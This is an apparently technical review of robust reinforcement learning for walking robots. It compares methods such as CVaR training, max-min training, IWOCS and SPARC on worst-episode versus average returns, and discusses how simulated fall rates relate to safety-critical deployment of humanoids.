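For the one set of policies Zhao trained, the correction raises the walker's mean return at both heavier torso masses without noticeably lowering it at normal mass. It probably also raises P10 at five times the mass. The results don't support a general claim that the method mainly helps the worst episodes, since that pattern is absent at triple mass and unknown for the other shifts. They also don't support the link to safety-critical deployment, because the walker can't perform its task with either heavy torso.

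Some of the missing evidence may not require new experiments. If Zhao still has the individual returns, they would be enough to compute P10 for each policy under every shift, including the weaker gearing, with bootstrap intervals for the differences. Recordings of the episodes would show how long the walker stayed upright and how far it travelled.

The most useful new test would cover torso masses between normal and double. The baseline averages only 40 at double mass, so it must lose the ability to walk somewhere in that range. Near that point, the robot should complete the walk in some episodes and fall in others, and a higher P10 could mean that it had stopped falling. The experts would need to train on some of these masses and be tested on others.

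Such a test could also count changed outcomes in both directions, as Wang and colleagues did for the household robot. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that among 119,920 matched episodes for the Go2, a four-legged robot, 681 changed from failure to success and 335 from success to failure. The paper reweights its episodes to estimate everyday failure rates, so these counts don't measure those rates directly. At Zhao's two heavy torso masses, the same count would probably show 30 failures before and 30 after.

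Repeating the whole procedure from several training seeds would show whether the P10 gain at five times the mass comes from the method or from one lucky set of policies. Training an ordinary controller from scratch on heavy torsos would also help. If that controller walks, Zhao's correction recovers very little of what is possible. If it can't walk either, the motors may be too weak for the load, in which case no change to the policy would help.

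## Whether robustness methods trade the worst episodes against the average

Zhao left the walker's controller unchanged and added a correction. Most robustness methods instead change the quantity that training maximizes, which determines which episodes are most worth improving. Whether improving the worst episodes lowers the average depends partly on the quantity chosen and partly on how well the training works.

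### What each objective rewards

| Training objective | What it maximizes | Returns it tends to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Average return over randomly drawn instances | Whichever are easiest to raise |
| Max-min training | Average return in the worst instance | All returns in that instance, good and bad |
| Adversarial disturbance | Average return while an opponent disturbs the robot | Those of episodes where a push would cause a fall |
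| CVaR | Average of the worst fraction of episodes | The low percentiles |
| Entropy regularization | Average return plus a bonus for varied actions | Those of episodes that come close to failure |

Domain randomization counts falls through their effect on the average return. Suppose a walker falls in one of ten episodes and earns 300, while it earns 3000 in each of the other nine. Preventing the fall raises the average by 270. Walking faster in the other nine episodes, for 300 more points in each, raises it by the same amount, so training rewards both improvements equally.

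Max-min training optimizes only for performance on the worst instance. If a walker does worst at triple torso mass, walking better at double mass does not improve the training objective.

An adversary that acts during the episode is harder to handle than a fixed heavy torso because it can push hardest when the robot is off balance. Training against it can make the robot more cautious than real conditions require. Tanabe and colleagues tested M3DDPG, a method that assumes the worst physical parameters at every step. On a walker with two varied parameters, its average return was 390 in the worst instance and 1630 overall. A version of their own max-min method that used the same learning algorithm but kept the parameters fixed during each episode reached 850 and 2390.

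### CVaR as a game against a limited adversary

CVaR also has an adversary hidden in it. Averaging the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes gives the same number as letting an opponent change how likely each trajectory is, within a limit:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}[wR]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[w]=1$$

Here $w$ is the factor by which the opponent multiplies a trajectory's probability, and the second condition makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This formula is called the dual form of CVaR. The opponent lowers the average return the most by applying the largest permitted factor to the trajectories with the lowest returns, until the new probabilities add up to 1. The result is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories.

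Suppose a walker crosses two patches of floor, each with a 20% chance of being slippery. With $\alpha=0.1$, the opponent can make any trajectory at most ten times as likely.

| Slippery patches | Return | Normal probability | Opponent's probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3000 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2000 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 1.875 |
| Two | 300 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |

The mean return is 2572 under the normal probabilities and 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 2000 = 1320 under the opponent's. Averaging the worst 10% of episodes directly also gives 1320, because they consist of the 4% with two slippery patches and another 6% with one.

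The opponent can do this by changing the floor one patch at a time. It raises the chance that the first patch is slippery from 0.2 to 0.7, a factor of 3.5. If that patch is slippery, it raises the chance that the second is slippery to 0.57, a factor of about 2.86, and the two factors multiply to 10. The limit applies to the whole trajectory, so a large change early means later changes must be smaller.

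A policy with a high CVaR is therefore protected to some extent against a floor that is more slippery than expected. But the opponent can only reweight trajectories that already have some probability. If training never includes a torso five times the normal mass, reweighting cannot add one, so a high CVaR over the training range guarantees nothing out of distribution.

The other objectives can also be described in terms of an opponent. With $\alpha=1$, the opponent can't change anything, so the objective is the ordinary average. In max-min training, the opponent picks the environment instance but can't affect luck within it. With CVaR over episodes, it can exploit both difficult instances and bad luck, up to the limit.

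### Why learning only from bad episodes is inefficient

The obvious way to maximize CVaR is to run many episodes and learn only from the worst. With $\alpha=0.1$, this discards 90% of the data. *EPOpt*, for example, discarded 216 of its 240 hopper episodes in each update. The remaining episodes give a noisier estimate of how the policy should change.

Training only on the worst episodes also leaves out examples of success. If a walker tries a steadier gait in some episodes and completes them, those episodes are no longer among the worst, so training discards them and compares only the falls. If all the falls have returns of about 300, there is nothing to learn from comparing them, even though the discarded episodes contain a solution.

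*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but limits how much a good one can count. Training then maximizes the average capped return, where $C$ is the cap:

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)]$$

With a cap of 2100 in the ten-episode example from the start, the baseline's seven completed walks each count as 2100 and its three falls count in full, so its capped average is 1590. Method A, which prevented the falls, averages 2080, and Method B, whose agent walked faster but fell sooner, averages 1530. Like CVaR, the capped mean ranks Method B below the baseline.

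The right cap makes the two problems equivalent. For any policy and any cap,

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(R,C)]\le \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)+(1-\alpha)\,C$$

because the worst fraction $\alpha$ contributes at most $\alpha$ times its average and no other episode contributes more than $C$. The two sides are equal when $C$ is the policy's own percentile at $\alpha$. So if the cap is that percentile for the policy with the highest possible CVaR, no other policy can have a higher capped mean.

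Nobody knows this percentile before training, so the experimenter has to estimate it. If the cap were 400, the baseline's current P20, most of the baseline's falls would count as much as a completed walk. The method would be equivalent to ordinary training on the average return if the cap were very high.

### Max-min training against domain randomization

M2TD3, the max-min method of Tanabe and colleagues, trains a critic that takes the physical parameters as an extra input and predicts the return for each setting. Training simultaneously adjusts the policy to raise this prediction and the parameters to lower it. Since there may be several regions of bad settings, the method tracks five candidate settings and replaces any that come too close together or are rarely the worst. On a balancing task with a varied pole mass, the worst-instance return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and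 907 with ten.

The main comparison covers 19 tasks, each with one to three varied parameters, and uses ten training runs per method. Tanabe and colleagues ran each final policy for 30 episodes at each of 10, 100 or 1000 settings, depending on the number of varied parameters. The table gives the average return at the worst setting, then the average over all settings. The ant is a four-legged robot. RARL is the adversarial method of Pinto and colleagues, adapted so that its adversary chooses the physical parameters.

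| Task (varied parameters) | Domain randomization | M2TD3 | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 468 / 1890 | 533 / 2510 | 334 / 660 |
| Walker (3) | 1320 / 4480 | 1940 / 4270 | 0 / 210 |
| Half-cheetah (3) | 1090 / 5540 | 930 / 3790 | −810 / −210 |
| Ant (2) | 1640 / 6320 | 4130 / 5440 | −1770 / −1000 |
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 57 / 918 | 356 / 613 | 2 / 307 |

The trade is clearest for the ant, where M2TD3 gains about 2500 points in the worst instance and loses about 900 on average. Both differences are many times their standard errors. M2TD3 does better on both measures for the hopper and worse on both for the half-cheetah.

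The trade-off appears in only seven of the 19 tasks, where M2TD3 has a higher worst-instance return but a lower average than domain randomization. M2TD3 is ahead on both measures in six tasks and behind on both in the other six. Some of these differences are small, including both walker differences in the table, so the exact split could easily change with new training runs.

In some tasks, M2TD3 loses on both the worst case and the average. If max-min training worked perfectly, no other method could have a better worst instance, so these losses must partly reflect training that fell short of its objective. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimizing the worst case is less stable than optimizing an average. Their softer variant, which pursues the worst case less strictly, beats M2TD3 on both measures in five tasks. Some of the lost average in the other tasks may therefore come from unstable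 training rather than an unavoidable conflict between the worst case and the average.

RARL doesn't show a trade-off either, because it loses on average in all 19 tasks and in the worst instance in 18. Tanabe and colleagues attribute the losses to RARL's alternating between improving the policy and the adversary, which can diverge even in simple cases. Their RARL implementation also uses DDPG, which is older than the TD3 algorithm that M2TD3 uses. When they built their own method on DDPG, it still beat RARL on most tasks, but by a smaller margin.

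Each of these worst-instance returns is a mean of 30 episodes, not an episode percentile, so it can rise without any change in the episodes where the ant falls. The lowest of many noisy means also tends to underestimate the true worst mean. If all 1000 settings had a true mean of 3000 and each estimate had a standard error of 100, the lowest estimate would be around 2680. This bias is larger for a policy whose returns vary more, so rerunning each policy's worst setting with new seeds would give a fairer comparison.

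The test settings also come from the same range as the training settings, so they are in-distribution for all three methods. The results don't show how the methods perform outside that range.

### A method that helps the hopper and hurts the ant

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) breaks the max-min problem into ordinary training problems. Its method, IWOCS, trains a policy for one setting, searches for the setting where that policy does worst, and trains another policy there. It then combines the two policies and searches again. In each situation, the combined controller follows the policy whose critic predicts the lowest return, in case the conditions are bad. If the situation is unlike anything in the critics' training data, the controller uses a policy trained with domain randomization instead.

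Zouitine and colleagues use 11 of the tasks above and express each result relative to two reference methods. In the worst-instance comparison, a score of 0 matches TD3 trained on one standard setting and a score of 1 matches M2TD3. IWOCS scores 6.34 for the hopper with two varied parameters, so it improves on TD3 by 6.34 times as much as M2TD3 does. The score doesn't measure how well the hopper moves, but readers can convert the scores back to returns using the raw returns that Tanabe and colleagues published for the rival methods.

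| Task (varied parameters) | IWOCS score, worst instance | IWOCS return, worst / average (converted) | Domain randomization, worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2) | 6.34 | 3250 / 3750 | 468 / 1890 |
| Walker (3) | 2.10 | 3900 / 5850 | 1320 / 4480 |
| Inverted pendulum (2) | 2.82 | 1000 / 1000 | 57 / 918 |
| Half-cheetah (3) | 0.56 | 250 / 6200 | 1090 / 5540 |
| Ant (2) | −0.27 | 900 / 5550 | 1640 / 6320 |

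The pendulum offers a check on the conversion, since 1000 is the highest return it can earn.

M2TD3 averages 533 in its worst hopper instance, which suggests that the hopper usually fell early there. IWOCS averages about 3250 in its own worst instance, well above the 2500 that roughly marks a completed episode for Rajeswaran and colleagues, and its overall average is also much higher. The low worst-instance returns of the other methods were therefore a limit of those methods rather than a sign that the setting was too hard, and overcoming that limit didn't lower the hopper's average return.

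On the half-cheetah, by contrast, IWOCS scores more than 600 points higher than domain randomization on average but more than 800 points lower in the worst instance. On the ant, IWOCS scores below domain randomization on both measures, and its worst-instance score is below even that of plain TD3. Zouitine and colleagues suspect that extreme settings are the cause, because an ant with almost no mass or friction moves chaotically and gives the method misleading data.

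IWOCS scores higher than domain randomization on both the average and the worst instance in six of the 11 tasks, higher on the average but lower on the worst instance in three, and lower on both in two. SAC itself may account for part of the gain, because IWOCS trains its policies with SAC, while the domain-randomized policies and M2TD3 use TD3. Domain randomization with SAC and the same training budget would be the right baseline.

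### Policies that adjust to the conditions

If heavy loads call for short steps and light loads for long ones, a single fixed gait has to be a compromise. A policy that can distinguish the loads may avoid this by adjusting its gait. IWOCS adapts by switching between policies, and two other methods adapt in different ways.

Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, train a set of options, which are short skills that a higher-level policy chooses between. Their method, OC3, raises the average return while keeping the tail above a threshold $\zeta$:

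$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}(R)\ge \zeta$$

The training penalizes missing the threshold and increases the penalty for as long as the tail is too low. Once the tail meets the threshold, improving it further brings no extra benefit, and training can focus on raising the average return.

Hiraoka and colleagues compared OC3 with training on the average alone, on the worst parameters alone, and on the worst 10% of episodes as in *EPOpt*. They used a walker, a half-cheetah and a hopper that had to get past a block of ice, each with two ways of drawing the physical parameters, and trained every method 36 times. For each of the six environments, they set $\zeta$ to the best tail result among the other methods. OC3 beat that threshold in all six. It also had a higher average than the two methods trained only on bad cases.

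This is strong evidence that training exclusively on the worst cases gives up average return unnecessarily. OC3's tail measure is also more relevant here than a worst-instance mean, because it averages the worst 10% of episodes and includes bad luck as well as difficult physics. But Hiraoka and colleagues draw no conclusion about how OC3's average return compares with that of the policies trained only for the average. That comparison would show whether OC3 gave up average return to improve its worst episodes.

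In the half-cheetah task, OC3 learned one option for running and another for steadying the body, and it used the second mainly when the physical parameters were unusual. If the robot slows down only when it has to, its returns in ordinary episodes need not fall.

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, give the policy a memory instead. Their method, SPARC, trains an expert policy that receives the current conditions, such as the wind, as input. At the same time, it trains a second policy to infer those conditions from its last 50 observations and actions. Only the second policy is needed after training. An older method, RMA, has the same two parts but finishes training the expert before it trains the second.

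Grooten and colleagues trained hoppers, walkers and half-cheetahs in a range of winds and tested them over a range twice as wide. The table gives mean returns over the winds outside the training range, with standard errors from five training runs.

| Policy | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 10,018 ± 476 | 1348 ± 54 | 2528 ± 264 |
| RMA | 9034 ± 634 | 1308 ± 46 | 2306 ± 222 |
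| History only | 8760 ± 162 | 1367 ± 68 | 1535 ± 144 |
| Current observation only | 5725 ± 1625 | 1274 ± 134 | 2496 ± 221 |

SPARC has the highest mean for two of the three robots, but neither lead over RMA is large enough to rule out chance. Even its lead of 984 on the half-cheetah has a standard error of about 790. SPARC is ahead in most wind conditions and RMA in others, which the mean does not show. Grooten and colleagues report no return percentiles, so it is unclear whether SPARC improved the worst episodes or the good ones.

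Their experiments in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* come closer to an answer, because they report how many cars completed a lap. Training used about 400 cars, and testing used about 100 unusual ones. Lap times are relative to the game's own driver, so lower is better, and a car that never completed a lap counts as 2. The last column shows the average for completed laps alone, calculated by removing those 2s.

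| Track and policy | Familiar cars | Unusual cars | Unusual cars that finished | Unusual cars, completed laps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Valley, SPARC | 1.000 | 1.049 | 98.1% | 1.030 |
| Grand Valley, history only | 0.990 | 1.083 | 92.6% | 1.009 |
| Nürburgring, SPARC | 1.025 | 1.120 | 89.0% | 1.011 |
| Nürburgring, history only | 0.998 | 1.120 | 86.7% | 0.986 |

On both tracks, SPARC completes laps with more of the unusual cars, but its completed laps are slower. It seems to give up speed in the good cases to finish laps in the bad ones, though the slower times aren't conclusive evidence of this, because they include difficult cars that the other policy couldn't handle and that may be slow under any policy. SPARC is also slower with the familiar cars, by about 1% on Grand Valley and 3% on the Nürburgring. On a third, much shorter track, it is slower with both familiar and unusual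 cars.

### Safety by slowing down

Entropy regularization rewards a policy for keeping its choice of actions varied. With $\mathcal{H}$ for the entropy of that choice, $\gamma$ for the discount on later steps and $\tau$ for the weight of the bonus, known as the temperature, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t+\tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\right]$$

Practitioners usually value the entropy bonus because it encourages exploration during training. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) argues that it also makes the finished policy safer, provided that the penalty for failure is large enough. In a state with $n$ safe actions, a policy that must avoid failure can have an entropy of at most $\ln n$. The bonus can therefore reach 1.39 times the temperature with four safe actions, but is zero with one. As a result, the policy tends to avoid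 states with few safe actions.

In a small grid world with a cliff, a higher temperature moved the policy's preferred path further from the edge. This made the path longer, but stronger random disturbances of the actions were less likely to push the agent over. Massiani and colleagues also tested a simulated hopper, which became more robust by moving more slowly or standing still.

A policy can improve its worst episodes while lowering its average. Under Gymnasium's rewards, a hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1000. Suppose it previously earned 3000 in 80% of episodes and fell in the rest, with a return of 300. Standing still would raise P10 from 300 to 1000 and cut the mean from 2460 to 1000. The robot would stop falling because it would no longer go anywhere. Stopping is the right response to danger for some robots, but the rise in P10 doesn't mean that this one hops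 better.

Massiani and colleagues define robustness as avoiding failure when action noise is stronger than in training. A gait that tolerates badly executed actions may still fail when the torso is heavier, because that is a different kind of shift.

### How much robust methods gain today

*RobustRLlib*, by Chen and colleagues, is the broadest recent benchmark, with 17 robust methods and 273 changed conditions. Its main comparison tests 14 of the robust methods against six standard ones in 220 conditions, covering locomotion, manipulation, navigation and driving. Scores are scaled so that typical reference returns fall at 0 and 100. The robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest shifts and 5.1 points higher under the strongest, where both groups scored lower.

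So the average advantage is real but shrinks where robustness matters most. Part of it may also come from other differences between the methods, such as the amount of training. ATLA, which trains against an adversary that distorts the robot's observations, trained for about 5 million steps, while plain PPO trained for 2 million. Chen and colleagues took these step counts from ATLA's original release.

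A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it would do well. ATLA-SA, a variant of ATLA designed for distorted observations, also did best when the robot's actions were disturbed. Domain randomization with SAC did best under changed physics and delayed actions. When several shifts occurred together, the two strongest methods dropped below half their normal score.

These are means, but the benchmark also includes failure counts for the drawer task and the humanoid. SPiDR, a method designed for safety, and PPO with domain randomization both succeeded about 99.6% of the time at opening a drawer with a robot arm. SPiDR kept the strain on the arm's joints within a set budget in 84% of episodes. The domain-randomized policy exceeded that budget in every episode, which can't be seen from its success rate. On this task, the safer method did not reduce task success.

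On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest returns stayed up for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes with delayed actions. Chen and colleagues measured those returns under different conditions, so this isn't a direct trade between speed and falls, but it shows that a policy can earn a high return in one set of difficult conditions and still fall often in another.

### What running tasks can hide

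A January 2026 study of CVaR training argues that running tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Gymnasium's hopper, walker and half-cheetah, can obscure risk-averse behaviour. This objection affects most of the evidence above.

A walker that falls early in an episode can lose 2700 points, so training only for the average already strongly discourages falling. A policy trained to be cautious may therefore learn much the same gait as an ordinary one. If their worst episodes have similar returns, this could mean that caution doesn't lower average return in general, or just that this task never required a choice between the two.

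A better test would include a risky option with a higher average return than the safe one. Suppose a shortcut earns 4000 nine times out of ten and 300 otherwise, while a longer route always earns 3200. The shortcut has the higher mean, at 3630, but its CVaR for the worst 10% is only 300. An agent trained to maximize the mean should therefore take the shortcut, and one trained to maximize CVaR should take the longer route. If an agent trained with a supposedly risk-averse method still takes the shortcut, the method is not risk-averse.

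The objection is weaker for tests with widely varying physics. Domain randomization and M2TD3 clearly behaved differently on the ant task, so that task did involve a trade-off between the worst episodes and the average. The objection is strongest where the physics is fixed and only the starting position varies slightly, since a competent walker may then have almost no bad episodes to improve.

### Which costs the studies found

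A method can raise average return while making the worst episodes worse. IWOCS did this on the half-cheetah, if performance on the worst instance is used as a proxy for the worst episodes. But the test range in that comparison matched the training range, and none of these locomotion comparisons reports episode percentiles under conditions the policies hadn't trained on. The trade-off is therefore mostly unmeasured for out-of-distribution episodes.

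In the racing experiments, SPARC was slower than a simpler policy with the cars used in training. Zhao's fine-tuned walker also lost some of its performance under normal conditions. It is unclear whether M2TD3 and IWOCS have a similar loss, because their published averages combine normal and extreme settings.

The strongest evidence is for the opposite trade, in which the worst case improves but the average falls. This happened with M2TD3 in seven of 19 tasks when compared with domain randomization, and the hopper that stood still is an extreme example. But M2TD3 improved both numbers in six tasks, and IWOCS did so in six of 11, so the trade isn't inevitable. All of these comparisons except the hopper's use worst-instance means. Each M2TD3 policy ran 30 episodes at every setting, up to 30,000 in total, so the missing percentiles could be computed without new training if the individual returns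 still exist.

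## From simulated percentiles to a safety-critical deployment decision

Even if those missing percentiles showed a clear gain, someone would still have to decide whether the robot may walk near people. In a simulator, a fall reduces the reward and the robot resets for the next episode, but a single fall in a warehouse can injure somebody or wreck the robot.

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that the average humanoid robot now in development is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. A two-legged robot has to keep balancing to stay up, so a serious fault can drop that weight on someone nearby. Falls also damage hardware, so Shi, Bai and colleagues, in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023), put preventing falls ahead of following speed commands precisely. The question is becoming practical. In September 2026, Agility Robotics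 unveiled a humanoid meant to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

### From a percentile to a tolerable rate

The decision starts with defining the harmful event. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, count a simulated humanoid as fallen when its head drops below a fixed height. A low return is a poor substitute for such a definition, because a walker that falls at step 990 of 1000 earns almost the full return, while one that stands still all episode earns little without falling.

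Next comes a tolerable rate. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If $b$ is the benefit of one mile and $c$ the cost of one accident, driving is worthwhile only if the accident rate per mile is below

$$p_{\max}=\frac{b}{c}=10^{-8}$$

This is a break-even point, and an acceptable rate may be much lower, since the people at risk are often not those who benefit.

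A full episode for the simulated walker lasts eight seconds, so a policy that falls in 10% of episodes falls about once every 80 seconds of walking. An operator who can accept one fall per 1000 hours needs a rate of about one in 450,000 episodes, which is far lower than the one in ten that corresponds to P10.

Any such rate also depends on the mix of conditions tested. If a third of the test episodes have a slippery floor but only a tenth of the real trips will, the overall fall rate needs reweighting before anyone compares it with the limit.

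The last step is to measure harm separately from return, because a policy can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Safe on average, with a tail far over budget

Tetteh and Fleming measured both for policies in Safety-Gymnasium, a library of simulated tasks that count safety violations as a cost. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push an object while avoiding hazards, and each step in violation adds to the cost. An episode lasts up to 1000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if the ten most costly episodes averaged no more than 25. That average is the CVaR for the worst 10%, listed as "tail cost" in the table.

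| Algorithm on PointGoal1 | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

All five algorithms are designed to keep the average cost within the budget. Only CPO did so, with a mean cost of 19, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139, and it barely performed the task. Across this and two other navigation tasks, the tail cost was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

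In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task behind those multiples, the mean cost is over budget, so the average already shows that the policy is unsafe. Among the nine, only CPO's has a mean within budget that hides the danger. The highest multiple, 18.2, also comes from a single training run. A clearer second example of hidden danger is the PointPush1 task, where Tetteh and Fleming's own algorithm, OQ-SAC, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204.

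They then tried four ways of enforcing the constraint more strictly on PointGoal1. One made the policy avoid states from which a violation was likely. Another gave it the remaining budget as an input. The third raised the penalty when recent episodes had a high tail cost, and the fourth predicted the whole distribution of future costs for each action. As the penalties grew, the robot stopped doing its task and the return fell towards zero, but the tail cost stayed at an unsafe level, above about 130.

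Locomotion went differently. There the cost is 1 for every step above a speed limit.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return / tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return / tail cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 2868 / 0 | 3255 / 597 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1164 / 97 |
| Ant | 2656 / 0.9 | 2909 / 6.1 |
| Walker | 1617 / 10.7 | 1273 / 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on the walker. It penalizes actions according to the worst quarter of their predicted costs, but a version that penalized the average predicted cost was also tail-safe on the half-cheetah and hopper, with a return of 1246 on the hopper. SAC-Lagrangian was tail-safe on those two tasks too when it trained with a budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25, although this was tested in only one run per task and its half-cheetah return was only 1693.

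Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. On the half-cheetah, all 200 test episodes of one OQ-SAC policy were within budget, with a median return of 2931. On PointButton1, a navigation task, only 7% of episodes were within budget. On PointGoal2, some episodes were safe, but their return was close to zero.

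Keeping most episodes safe isn't enough by itself. In a single training run with two hazards on PointGoal1, 94 of 100 episodes were within budget, but the tail cost was 116. The six unsafe episodes must therefore have averaged at least 177, about seven times the budget. That policy's mean return was also slightly negative.

A simpler explanation, the type of task, also fits the results. In a locomotion task, a robot can obey a speed limit by slowing down and still move forward. In a navigation task, a hazard may lie on the way to the goal, so avoiding it can mean not getting there. As Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge, the tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

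The costs in the locomotion results do not measure falls either. A hopper that falls immediately never breaks the speed limit, so its episode ends with a cost of zero. If the reward is the same as in Gymnasium, a hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1000, so OQ-SAC's mean of 877 implies that some of its "safe" episodes ended early. Return alone can also hide speeding. Faster running earns more reward, so a policy's P10 can rise because it breaks the speed limit in more episodes.

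Finally, the study tests varied resets, not deliberate distribution shift. Each navigation episode has a new layout of the same kind as in training. The poor returns in the tail therefore occurred in-distribution, and the results don't show how much worse they would be with a heavier robot or a slippery floor.

### One fall in 110,000 episodes

A hundred episodes are enough to find tails as heavy as these, but a policy fit to work near people should fail far less often. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, starting from varied poses. The typical trained policy fell once in 110,000 episodes, so its P10, P1 and even P0.01 all come from episodes without a fall. A test of 1000 episodes would have a 99% chance of including no falls. The zero-failure bound from earlier would then give an upper limit of 0.3%, which is correct but about 330 times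 the true rate.

Uesato and colleagues instead choose the starting poses most likely to cause a fall. The finished policy almost never fails, so it provides too little data to learn which poses those are. But earlier versions fell much more often, and the training process had already recorded when. The researchers used these records to train a network that takes the starting pose and the stage of training and predicts the chance of a fall. To search for a failure, the program draws many poses at random, runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the robot falls.

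| Median over five policies | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: time to find a fall | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Simulated car: episodes to find a crash | 1000 | 5 |

Including the 70 minutes spent training the predictor for the humanoid, the method was about 61 times faster. A simpler method, which reran the poses that had caused falls during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid policies, because that policy had learned to handle all of those poses.

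A fall found this way doesn't show how often falls happen, since the search deliberately picks bad starts. To estimate the rate, the experimenter has to correct for that choice by weighting each episode:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ ends in a fall and 0 otherwise, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of its starting pose under normal conditions, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability of that pose in the test. Suppose difficult poses make up 1% of normal starts but half of the starts in a 1000-episode test. Each difficult episode then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If ten of the 500 difficult episodes end in a fall and none of the others do, the estimated fall rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1000, or one in 5000.

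With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's fall rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. Random testing needed 510,000, more than the 300,000 episodes used for training. The estimate also helped them choose between policies. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid policy, so it couldn't rank those 36. The version chosen with the guided method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

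The method depends on the finished policy failing in ways similar to earlier versions of it. If late training introduces a new kind of fall, the predictor may assign it a low risk, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. The search also uses only starting poses within the training range, so it finds rare failures under familiar conditions and misses those that occur under distribution shift.

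In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) recount how later researchers applied adversarial testing to automated vehicles, flight-management software and four-legged robots. Khor and Weng also point to recent doubts about this approach, because a policy that withstands an artificial attacker doesn't always do well in ordinary conditions. They tested this on a real robot.

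### Five centimetres, and a real floor

Shi and colleagues trained a controller for the Aliengo, a 21 kg four-legged robot, to do well in the worse half of its predicted outcomes. When the simulated robot walked off a 0.4-metre platform, it landed successfully 92.7% of the time with their controller, against 43.5% with RMA, the two-part training method described earlier. From 0.45 metres, their controller's success rate fell to 30.5%, a drop that testing only up to 0.4 metres would have missed.

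They also simulated the robot carrying a 4.5 kg arm, although training had varied its body mass by at most 1 kg. They measured the average episode length as a share of the maximum. On flat ground with the arm held still, the risk-averse policy scored 0.987 and RMA 0.318. On rough ground with pushes, the risk-averse policy scored 0.317 and RMA 0.148.

These are large gains under a real shift in load, but average survival time isn't a fall rate. A score of 0.987 could mean that 1.3% of episodes ended in an immediate fall, or that 13% ended in a fall nine-tenths of the way through. On rough ground with pushes, at least 68% of the risk-averse policy's episodes must have ended early. Shi and colleagues show the physical robot regaining its balance after a push and a missed step, and refer to videos of further trials. This is good evidence that the controller works outside the simulator, but they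 give no count of real falls, so we can't tell from it how often the controller fails.

Khor and Weng measured the gap between simulation and reality. They took 13 training checkpoints of a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran each on the real robot as it stepped in place. They ranked the checkpoints by average reward on the real robot and compared that ranking with several predicted rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. Training reward correlated negatively with the real results. The correlation was below 0.25 for the simulator's ranking and for a ranking from simulations in which a trained attacker pushed the robot's joints and limbs.

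Their own predictor starts from the states the robot visited in simulation and reweights them, within a limit, to make the average reward as low as possible. This reweighting resembles what the opponent does in the dual form of CVaR. At the best setting of the limit, the predictor's correlation with the real ranking was 0.55.

In a second test, five checkpoints walked over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs. The simulator ranked them perfectly on a reward that combined several aspects of walking. On a reward for stability alone, its ranking's correlation with the real one was −0.3, and the worst-case estimate raised this to as much as 0.9. With five checkpoints, 0.9 means only one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. A random order has about a 1 in 24 chance of doing at least that well, and Khor and Weng tried several limits, so the result is encouraging but weak.

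They measured average rewards rather than falls or percentiles. But a simulator that can't reliably rank checkpoints by average reward probably shouldn't be trusted to rank them by their worst 10% of episodes, which depend more on slips, impacts and other contacts that are hard to simulate. The simulated attacker did poorly at ranking policies by average reward, but adversarial search could still help find falls that a developer can examine and try to fix.

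### What safety standards ask about falls

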